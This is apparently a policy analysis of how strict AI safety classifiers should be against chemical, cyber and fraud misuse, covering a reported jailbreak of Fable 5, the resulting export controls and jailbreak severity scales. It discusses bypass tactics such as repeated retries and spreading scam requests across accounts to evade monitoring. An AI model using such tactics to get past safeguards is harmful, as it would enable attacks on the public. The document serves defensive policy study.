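Other chemical tests measure knowledge alone. Reflection ran a trial with people to test how much its Beam model helps with biology, but for chemistry it used only the chemical section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test. It acknowledged that a high score doesn't show an ability to make weapons. Models had outscored human experts on this test by mid-2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 43.3% for the experts. Because most models beat experts on this test, it is little use for estimating how much more one of them would help an attacker.

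### One level or two?

Like Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework puts chemical and biological weapons in a single category, called "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI explained in a footnote that biological threats could be more severe, so it would prioritise biological tests and use the results to decide when a model had reached the thresholds for the whole category. It still promised safeguards against both.

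A shared level makes practical sense. Some of the knowledge overlaps, especially for toxins such as ricin, which come from living things. A single classifier is simpler to build and test, and an attacker can't get a more lenient decision by making a biological question look like a chemical one. The stricter level is also the more cautious choice while estimates of *s* and *D* are so poor.

Attackers can also switch from biological to chemical weapons. Aum did so when its biological weapons failed, and strict biological safeguards might push other groups to do the same. If ten more groups a year switched, *N* would rise from 20 to 30 and the limit would tighten from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15. That is a reason to leave some margin, but the limit would still be far looser than 1 in 1,000.

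The case for separate levels is that extra strictness prevents much less harm in chemistry than in biology. With the invented chemical inputs, cutting the bypass rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 prevents about $99 million of expected harm a year. With GovAI's estimate of $100 billion a year for biological attacks, the same cut prevents about $9.9 billion. If the stricter setting blocks as many harmless questions in both domains, it prevents a hundredth as much harm in chemistry for each harmless question blocked. Students, farmers and factory engineers also ask about toxic chemicals for ordinary reasons, so the stricter setting could block many harmless questions.

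Biological tests may also be a poor substitute for chemical ones. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated 69% of the chemical plans made with the model as giving expert-level instruction, but only 19% of the biological ones. The average estimated chance of mass casualties was 11% for the chemical plans and 2.6% for the biological ones. These scores don't measure uplift, but they suggest that a model could become useful for chemical attacks before a biological test gave any cause for concern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers should test each domain separately.

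A developer can use one classifier with two levels, applying the strict biological level to toxins and other overlapping subjects and a looser one to ordinary chemistry. The developer would need separate test results for each level, because a combined bypass rate could hide a weakness in either.

### Controls on precursor chemicals

The main downstream defence is control over precursors, the chemicals used to make the agent, and Aum faced few such controls. It bought large quantities of chemicals through front companies, and its chemist openly ordered laboratory equipment through the cult's known businesses. Making poison gas was not a crime in Japan, so the police couldn't prosecute the cult for it even after they found chemical traces of sarin production beside its plant. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Muir, 1999) identified control of materials and know-how as one of the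 main issues the case raised.

Precursor controls can reduce *D* as well as *s*, because a chemical attacker who gets only a tenth of the intended materials can make only about a tenth of the weapon. DNA screening, by contrast, has to catch nearly every dangerous order, because a small sample of a pathogen can grow. If precursor controls kept the largest 1% of attacks in the earlier example from killing more than 100 people each, the average would fall from 68 deaths to 19, and the limit would loosen from about 1 in 7 to about 1 in 2.

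Controls on bulk purchases are less useful against attacks like Aum's, because both used laboratory batches. Danzig and colleagues think the police would be more likely to notice a plant like Aum's today, but a group could still hide small-scale production. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because of precursor controls should therefore expect those controls to protect mainly against the largest attacks.

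A model could also help an attacker get around the controls. When Aum's chemist lacked one of the usual ingredients for the Tokyo batch, he used a substitute and got a less pure product, which better advice might have prevented. Requests to replace a controlled chemical in a weapon therefore warrant a stricter level than most chemistry requests, although a classifier may not reliably distinguish them from an engineer's search for a safer or cheaper ingredient. Questions about hiding a purchase from the authorities are easier to block because few legitimate chemists need to ask them.

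## Setting the level for cyberattacks

Safeguards against cyberattacks need two levels, one for routine crime and a stricter one for systemic attacks, which can harm thousands of organisations at once by targeting infrastructure or widely used software. Many routine crimes use commodity malware, ready-made malicious software that criminals buy and reuse.

### Routine crime and systemic attacks

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released a self-spreading program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers at companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

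An attack can also cause losses at many organisations without spreading to their systems. In September 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers that had lost their main customer.

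The table applies the formula to both levels, with a tolerance of $100 million a year.

| | Routine crime | Systemic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 20,000 | 20 |
| Success added by the model (s) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Damage per success (D) | $5 million | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly harm with no safeguards | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Highest tolerable bypass rate (b) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

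The values of *N* and *s* are invented. The $5 million is an average, set somewhat above the median of almost $3 million that Cyentia found for significant incidents because a few expensive incidents pull the average up. The $10 billion is the cost of NotPetya. It is close to the average for large events, which is about $8 billion if losses between $1 billion and $250 billion follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8, in line with the estimates by Henderson and colleagues.

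The limit for systemic attacks depends heavily on the average cost of a successful attack. The limit would loosen to 1 in 25 if that average matched the cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and tighten to 1 in 2,500 if it were $250 billion.

Capping the chance of an extreme event leads to a similar limit. By Henderson and colleagues' figures, about 1 in 165 events of at least $1 billion reaches $100–250 billion. An unsafeguarded model that added one such event a year would therefore have about a 0.6% yearly chance of adding one that large. Capping that chance at 1 in 10,000 requires a bypass rate of at most about 1 in 60, so the expected-harm limit of 1 in 100 is stricter.

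The input *s* is the least stable. A model that could carry out most of a systemic attack by itself might add 50 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 5, which would make the limit 1 in 1,000, the same as for contagious agents. Such a model would probably also raise *N*, because people without a skilled team could try. A running budget for damage, like the one Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed, is more workable for routine crime, because a developer can observe many small failures and correct them.

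### Fable 5's four categories

A developer can apply two levels only if its classifiers can tell which level each request belongs to. Anthropic says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 sort requests into four categories, based on how much each request helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, self-spreading malware | Block |
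| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

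These categories don't match the two levels. The prohibited category includes ransomware, which often hits a single company, and attacks on the internet's backbone, which could affect almost everyone. High-risk dual use includes routine break-in tests as well as security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. A developer could hold the infrastructure requests in both categories to 1 in 100 and the others to 1 in 10. Requests to find new flaws in widely used software should also get the stricter limit, because thousands of organisations may have the same flaw.

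The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The wider margin catches more harmful requests, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier's boundary is less likely to reach anything dangerous.

Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on the level. In the example above, each percentage point cut from the bypass rate prevents $10 million a year of routine harm and $100 million a year of systemic harm. If cutting one point means blocking another million harmless requests a year (an invented figure), the benefit per blocked request is $10 for routine crime and $100 for systemic attacks. Half an hour of an engineer's time lost to a blocked request may well cost an employer more than $10. The loss is smaller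 when Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers instead, can do the job.

### Why Mythos 5 went to vetted defenders

High-risk dual use is the hardest category for a classifier because the conversation often lacks the information that separates a legitimate request from a criminal one. A security tester hired by a bank and a thief who wants to rob it may ask for the same exploit. Blocking both would deny the tester the help of Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

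Anthropic therefore controlled access to these abilities by checking the user instead of the request. It gave members of Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. The programme began in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model and serves defenders and companies that maintain critical software. According to SC Media, about 200 organisations had access before Fable 5's release. Giving access to a fairly small group can protect many people, because a company that maintains widely used software can fix a flaw for all its customers.

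In the formula, vetting reduces *N*, while *b* for anyone inside the programme is close to 1. If each of the 200 organisations has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting the model reach someone who attempts a systemic attack, *N* is 0.2. With the same *s* and *D* as before, the expected harm is $100 million a year, which uses up the whole tolerance. Expanding the programme to 2,000 organisations without exceeding the tolerance would require vetting and account security ten times as reliable.

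Vetting had caused a dispute before the June release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that officials threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the company had been dealing with a global telecom firm and revoked the access without needing a threat.

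### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In the preceding weeks, a bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

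Other outside results were mixed. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful single-prompt cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN considers 11 a minimum because the shutdown interrupted its tests. The fall from 130 is large, but a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each one allows.

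On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

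The government's main concern was espionage and war. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. They took no action against other companies' models because they thought none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

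Officials also thought Anthropic had been careless. One complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A person familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies did not review the decision, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

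Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company had never promised complete resistance to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

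Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work from the model: finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. She argues that blocking this work would make the model worse for defenders. Kahn (2026) notes that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

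More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories work with these models, so their view of how the models compare deserves weight. But most had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions but criticised the lack of clear rules. Export-control lawyers questioned whether the rules cover a model that people only use remotely.

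Anthropic then tested whether Amazon's researchers had needed the bypass to get their results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. That judgement carries some weight because the same department had imposed the controls.

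On June 26, Lutnick sent a letter that allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

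### Does a narrow jailbreak breach the level?

The two sides disagreed partly about facts, but mostly about what the safeguards had to achieve. If the required level is that no one ever bypasses a safeguard, Amazon's finding was a breach, but no current model could meet that level. If the level is a limit on expected harm, a bypass matters only in proportion to the uplift it gives. An attacker who could have got the same output from Haiku 4.5 gains almost nothing from Fable 5, so *s* is close to zero and the bypass adds almost no expected harm at either level.

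This argument has one gap. Amazon's researchers worked with code whose flaws were either already public or deliberately planted. Such a test can show that the safeguard failed, but not whether the same technique would also have found difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the results in the report, so it doesn't answer that question. CAISI's tests are better evidence because its researchers examined the safeguards more generally.

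The government had better grounds for acting quickly than for its conclusion. A limit of 1 in 100 allows a universal jailbreak to work for less than four days a year. Fable 5 had been public for about three days when the government acted, so a universal jailbreak available since the launch would have used most of that time. Officials who couldn't yet tell whether the bypass was narrow had a reason to want a short pause. They had much less reason to keep the model offline for more than two weeks after Anthropic identified weaker models that could do the same thing.

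A pause would also have been easier to agree on if the government had stated beforehand how strong safeguards needed to be. CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

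After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four axes, which correspond roughly to terms in the formula.

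| Axis | What raises the score | Closest term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | s |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and tasks | b, through the share of requests it unlocks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort | N, because more people can try |
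| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | b, through the share of attackers who have it |

The developer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Because the levels grow exponentially, adding scores works much like multiplying the quantities they represent, which is what the formula does. A product is zero if any factor is zero, and the scale similarly rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it scores zero for capability gain, however broad or easy to find it is.

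Anthropic illustrates this rule with the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would get a higher grade than one that produced the same output today, which would get a CJS-0.

By the same rule, the flaws in Amazon's report would probably earn a CJS-0, since weaker models could find them all. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the rule is sound because blocking an output that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. The scale lets a developer raise the calculated grade but never lower it. A developer might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with others, or reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software.

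That last reason partly makes up for the lack of a separate damage axis. The formula needs *D* to distinguish an attack on one company from an attack like NotPetya. On the scale, damage affects the grade mainly through the top score for capability gain, which requires severe consequences, and through the developer's discretion. A jailbreak that helps only with commodity malware could therefore get the same grade as one that helps with attacks on power grids, even though the second needs a much faster response.

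CNAS proposes its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks covers how dangerous the output is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for one question, a longer conversation or an extended autonomous task. Anthropic's scale has no equivalent of depth, which matters a great deal for systemic attacks because they usually take many steps.

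### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes the stricter level more pressing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, the highest in its framework. It had confirmed the rating by September 1 and released Astra two days later. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High.

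OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two capabilities, either of which is enough for a Critical rating. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra produced a working attack on a well-protected browser. These results measure the model's underlying ability, so they bear on *s* and not on how often an attacker could get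 past the safeguards.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, or about 1 in 12. If attackers bypassed the safeguards at that rate, Astra would just meet the limit of 1 in 10 for routine crime but exceed the limit of 1 in 100 for systemic attacks more than eightfold.

But the refusal rate covers only the model itself. OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring across conversations and broader refusals for accounts it considers high-risk. To bring the overall bypass rate to 1 in 100, these layers would have to stop about 88% of the attempts that get past Astra's refusals. With Sol's refusal rate, they would have to stop almost 98%. If Astra's abilities raise *s* to 50 percentage points, the limit on the bypass rate becomes 1 in 1,000, and the added layers would have to stop almost 99% even with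 Astra's better refusals.

The refusal rate is less reassuring because people can retry. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of at least one success. For commodity malware, one answer may be all a criminal needs. A systemic attack takes many answers, so scattered failures would be much less useful for it than a technique that nearly always works. The average refusal rate doesn't show which kind of failure Astra has.

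The tests may also overstate the bypass rate, since they consist of jailbreaks and many ordinary criminals would make their requests without one. But OpenAI chose the tests, and an attacker would look for techniques the company had not thought of. A refusal rate of 91.5% is therefore good evidence of progress since Sol and fairly good evidence that the full set of safeguards meets the routine level, but it can't establish that Astra meets the systemic level.

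### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, rates the underlying model lower than OpenAI rated Astra. Anthropic uses two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new offensive capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but found it closer to Tier 2 than earlier models were.

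A model with that rating may not be much less capable than Astra. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to write exploits from crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so a developer shouldn't choose a bypass rate based on the name of a tier.

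Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests and passed the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, which holds for people who don't try to evade the classifiers. For people who do, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and says that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible. A high-severity jailbreak could still breach the systemic level if it stayed available for more than a few days.

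The new version also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, because attackers use that technique more often. Anthropic widened the safety margin again to allow for the model's greater ability, but expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Allowing source-code searches is consistent with the severity scale, since other models could already do many of them.

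### Patching and early access

Patching is the most important downstream defence, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that potential victims have fixed. In the Firefox test, for example, an earlier Claude model had found the crashes in version 147. Mozilla fixed the flaws behind them in version 148, so Mythos 5.1's exploits would threaten only people who had not updated.

Many people install updates late. About three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws it used, but many companies had not installed it. A patch can even help attackers in the meantime, because they can study it to identify the flaw. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits while allowing much of the work of finding flaws.

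Early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Suppose defenders use this time to fix 80% of the flaws that a jailbroken model would find, and everyone installs the fixes. In the systemic example, *s* falls from 5 percentage points to 1, and the limit loosens from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. If only half of potential victims install the fixes, *s* falls to 3 points and the limit loosens to about 1 in 60.

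Both companies use some form of early access. Glasswing members had a Mythos model about two months before Fable 5 became public. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers don't get direct access to the model, so more defenders can benefit without a matching rise in the number of people who could misuse it.

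Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them. In July 2026, the White House launched a federal clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check the findings and decide which flaws to fix first. Moussouris questioned whether it would close the gaps in process that recent incidents exposed. Until the clearinghouse has a record of getting patches installed, its existence gives developers little basis for loosening their safeguards.

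For routine crime, backups and intrusion detection provide much of the same protection by reducing the average loss, *D*. If they halved it, the limit would loosen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. They help less in a systemic attack, when repair teams are overstretched.

Strict model safeguards can also weaken these defences. Moussouris argues that oversensitive guardrails block defenders while their adversaries keep working, and that software flaws remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them. If a blocked defender leaves a flaw unfixed, an attacker may find it using a model with weaker safeguards or none. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once they do, blocking the same help on Fable will prevent few attacks.

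## Setting the level for fraud and scams

At fraud's present scale, safeguards against it can have a higher bypass rate than those in the other domains. Each successful fraud does limited damage, so a safeguard that stops half the attempts prevents about half the harm. But the total harm is already large, and automation could increase it enough to require much stricter safeguards.

### How much people lose, and how much involves AI

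The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of it. Reported losses were $8.6 billion from fake investments and $3.0 billion from business-email compromise. The average loss across the 453,000 fraud complaints was about $39,000, far more than the typical loss in the British survey data, probably because people are more likely to report large losses.

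Many victims never report the fraud. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) estimates losses at about seven times the FBI's total. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about unreported losses.

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). There were 4.06 million cases, with an average loss of about £315. These figures cover only the fraud known to members of UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

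The FBI linked $893 million of the American losses, about 4%, to AI. This is a poor measure of AI's role, because the FBI counts a complaint only if it refers to AI, and victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The count could also include cases where the scammer didn't use AI, such as a fake investment in an AI company.

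Even a perfect count wouldn't measure uplift, since some of these scams would have worked without a model. It would also cover only the scams that succeeded despite existing safeguards, so a developer can't use the $893 million as an estimate of the harm a model would cause without safeguards.

### Why it helps to stop only some scams

British banks' defences against unauthorised fraud were imperfect in 2025 but still prevented most of the loss. The banks stopped £1.68 billion, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission.

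Safeguards on a model can work the same way. The earlier scam example had 10 million attempts a year, a model that added 1 percentage point to the chance of success, and a loss of $5,000 per success. Each attempt that gets past the safeguards therefore adds $50 of expected loss. With a bypass rate of 40%, the yearly loss is $200 million. Halving the rate to 20% cuts the loss to $100 million, and halving the rate again to 10% saves another $50 million.

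Blocking a scammer can also make the scam unprofitable. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) describes security as making attacks harder, more expensive or riskier, and notes that large-scale benefit fraud may cost more than it pays. Suppose the model's help is worth $50 to a scammer and each attempt costs $10 in new accounts and time. If one attempt in five succeeds, the scammer spends $50 on average to gain $50 and has no reason to continue.

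If each try costs only $1, scammers can keep trying until a request gets through, and nearly all of them eventually succeed. A filter that blocks 80% of requests therefore has a bypass rate of 20% only if blocked scammers give up. Account bans and identity checks help by making retries more expensive.

The gain also shrinks if blocked scammers can get equally good help from another model at no extra cost. The table uses the same inputs and includes losses from scams written with either model.

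| Share of blocked scammers who switch | Yearly loss with b at 40% | Yearly loss with b at 20% | Saved by halving b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Half | $350 million | $300 million | $50 million |
| All | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |

In the last row, the safeguarded model gives no uplift because scammers already have something just as good. Switching to another model is a bigger problem for fraud than for advanced cyberattacks, since a persuasive email doesn't require a leading model. But switching usually has some drawbacks. A weaker model may write badly in the victim's language, and running a model privately takes equipment and some skill.

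### Phishing and scam-call experiments

In 2025, Reuters reporters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails. They sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. This shows that the chatbots' safeguards let through usable material. The test doesn't give a value for *s*, because it measured clicks rather than financial losses and had no human-written emails for comparison.

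Heiding and colleagues had made that comparison in a 2024 experiment with 101 participants in four groups, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic phishing emails got 12% of their recipients to click. Personalised emails got 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when an AI system did all the work, and 56% when a person helped the AI. Each group had only about 25 people, so small differences mean little, but the gap between generic and personalised emails is large.

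The value of *s* therefore depends on what the scammer would have done without the model. An expert gains almost nothing per email. For someone who would have sent generic emails, the click rate rises by 42 percentage points, and if one in forty people who click loses money, *s* is about 1 percentage point. Experts still save labour, which lets them write to many more people. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, so the main effect of automation may be on *N*.

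Phone scams may also become cheap to automate. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build agents that could talk to a victim and operate a website. The agents completed 36% of the scams, at an average cost of about 75 cents per success. But the researchers played the victims themselves, so the test measured whether the agents could carry out the steps of a scam, not whether they could deceive anyone. Current models are much more capable than those in any of these tests.

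### Why one request reveals so little

A routine email telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed can have the same wording as one that starts a business-email scam. These scams cost the average complainant about $123,000. A classifier for biological weapons can screen for dangerous subject matter, but a scam often consists of false statements in ordinary language.

Screening for scams one message at a time therefore blocks a lot of honest correspondence. If one writing request in 1,000 is for a scam, a classifier that catches 80% of scams and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would block about 12 harmless requests for each scam it catches.

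Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without a cyber element, so other safeguards have to catch them. Anthropic doesn't say whether its separate classifiers cover these scams or whether it counts them among the excluded topics it considers harmless, though its usage policy prohibits fraud. Of the remaining safeguards, offline monitoring is probably the most useful against scams because it can compare many messages.

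A scammer's intent is often easier to see across an account than in a single message. One account may write as a dozen people, all of whom eventually ask for money. Suppose a weak detector flags 30% of scam messages and 1% of ordinary ones. After 200 messages, a scammer's account would have about 60 flags and an ordinary account about two. If the developer reviewed accounts with at least 20 flags, it would find almost every scammer and almost no ordinary users.

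To avoid this, the scammer could spread the work over 20 accounts with ten messages each. A threshold of three flags would still catch about 62% of those accounts, along with roughly one ordinary account in 9,000. These figures assume that flags are independent. A company that sends payment reminders all day might be flagged repeatedly, so someone should review an account before the developer bans it.

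Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users used Claude to help with romance scams. Banning a service like that can affect thousands of people at once, so it is far more valuable than blocking a single message. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, influence operations and hacking operations. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

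That estimate is a good reason not to block every conversation about a suspicious message. But a company can count only the scammers it detects, so we can't calculate a bypass rate from the reports. A rise in bans could mean better detection or more scammers.

### Payment holds, refunds and phone networks

Banks can sometimes recover money after a victim has sent it. The FBI's recovery team asks banks to freeze stolen funds before criminals move them. In 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents, or 58%. However, those incidents equal less than 1% of the year's fraud complaints, and a freeze works only if someone notices the fraud quickly.

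Warning victims can work even earlier. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

The UK has tried to give banks a stronger reason to prevent scams. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The firms that sent and received the payment split the refund, which is capped at £85,000 per claim. Refunds alone don't reduce the total harm, because the criminal still has the money, but firms can avoid paying them by preventing scams.

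Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that losses fell by about 21% from their 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The policies cost firms an estimated £44–56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. One firm introduced payment holds along with new detection models, warnings and other controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the holds contributed.

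UK Finance's data seem to contradict this, because they show losses from authorised payment fraud rising by 19% in 2025. Seers, reporting for Reuters, puts the total at £576.4 million. Frontier Economics counted losses by the date of each payment, while UK Finance counted them by the date a firm closed the claim. In a July statement, UK Finance (2026) argued that payment dates miss recent romance and investment scams that victims haven't discovered yet. Frontier Economics agrees that it can't assess those slower scams and excludes them from its estimate.

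The 21% fall also doesn't isolate the policy's effect, because the rules applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence that the rules helped is that the five firms receiving the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five receiving the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere, since losses on international payments, which the refund rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Including that increase reduces the overall fall to about 10%.

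In the scam example, a 21% fall in losses would loosen the limit on the bypass rate only from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 4. The rules may also change. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because victims' outcomes still vary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Phone companies can block scam calls and texts, but only 17% of authorised payment fraud in the UK starts through telecoms, compared with 66% online. Even perfect blocking would stop about one case in six, and some of those scammers would move online. Phone companies can also warn banks in real time about a possible scam. When UK Finance and a large online platform tested the use of shared intelligence to screen adverts, detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30%.

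### Could fraud need a much stricter level?

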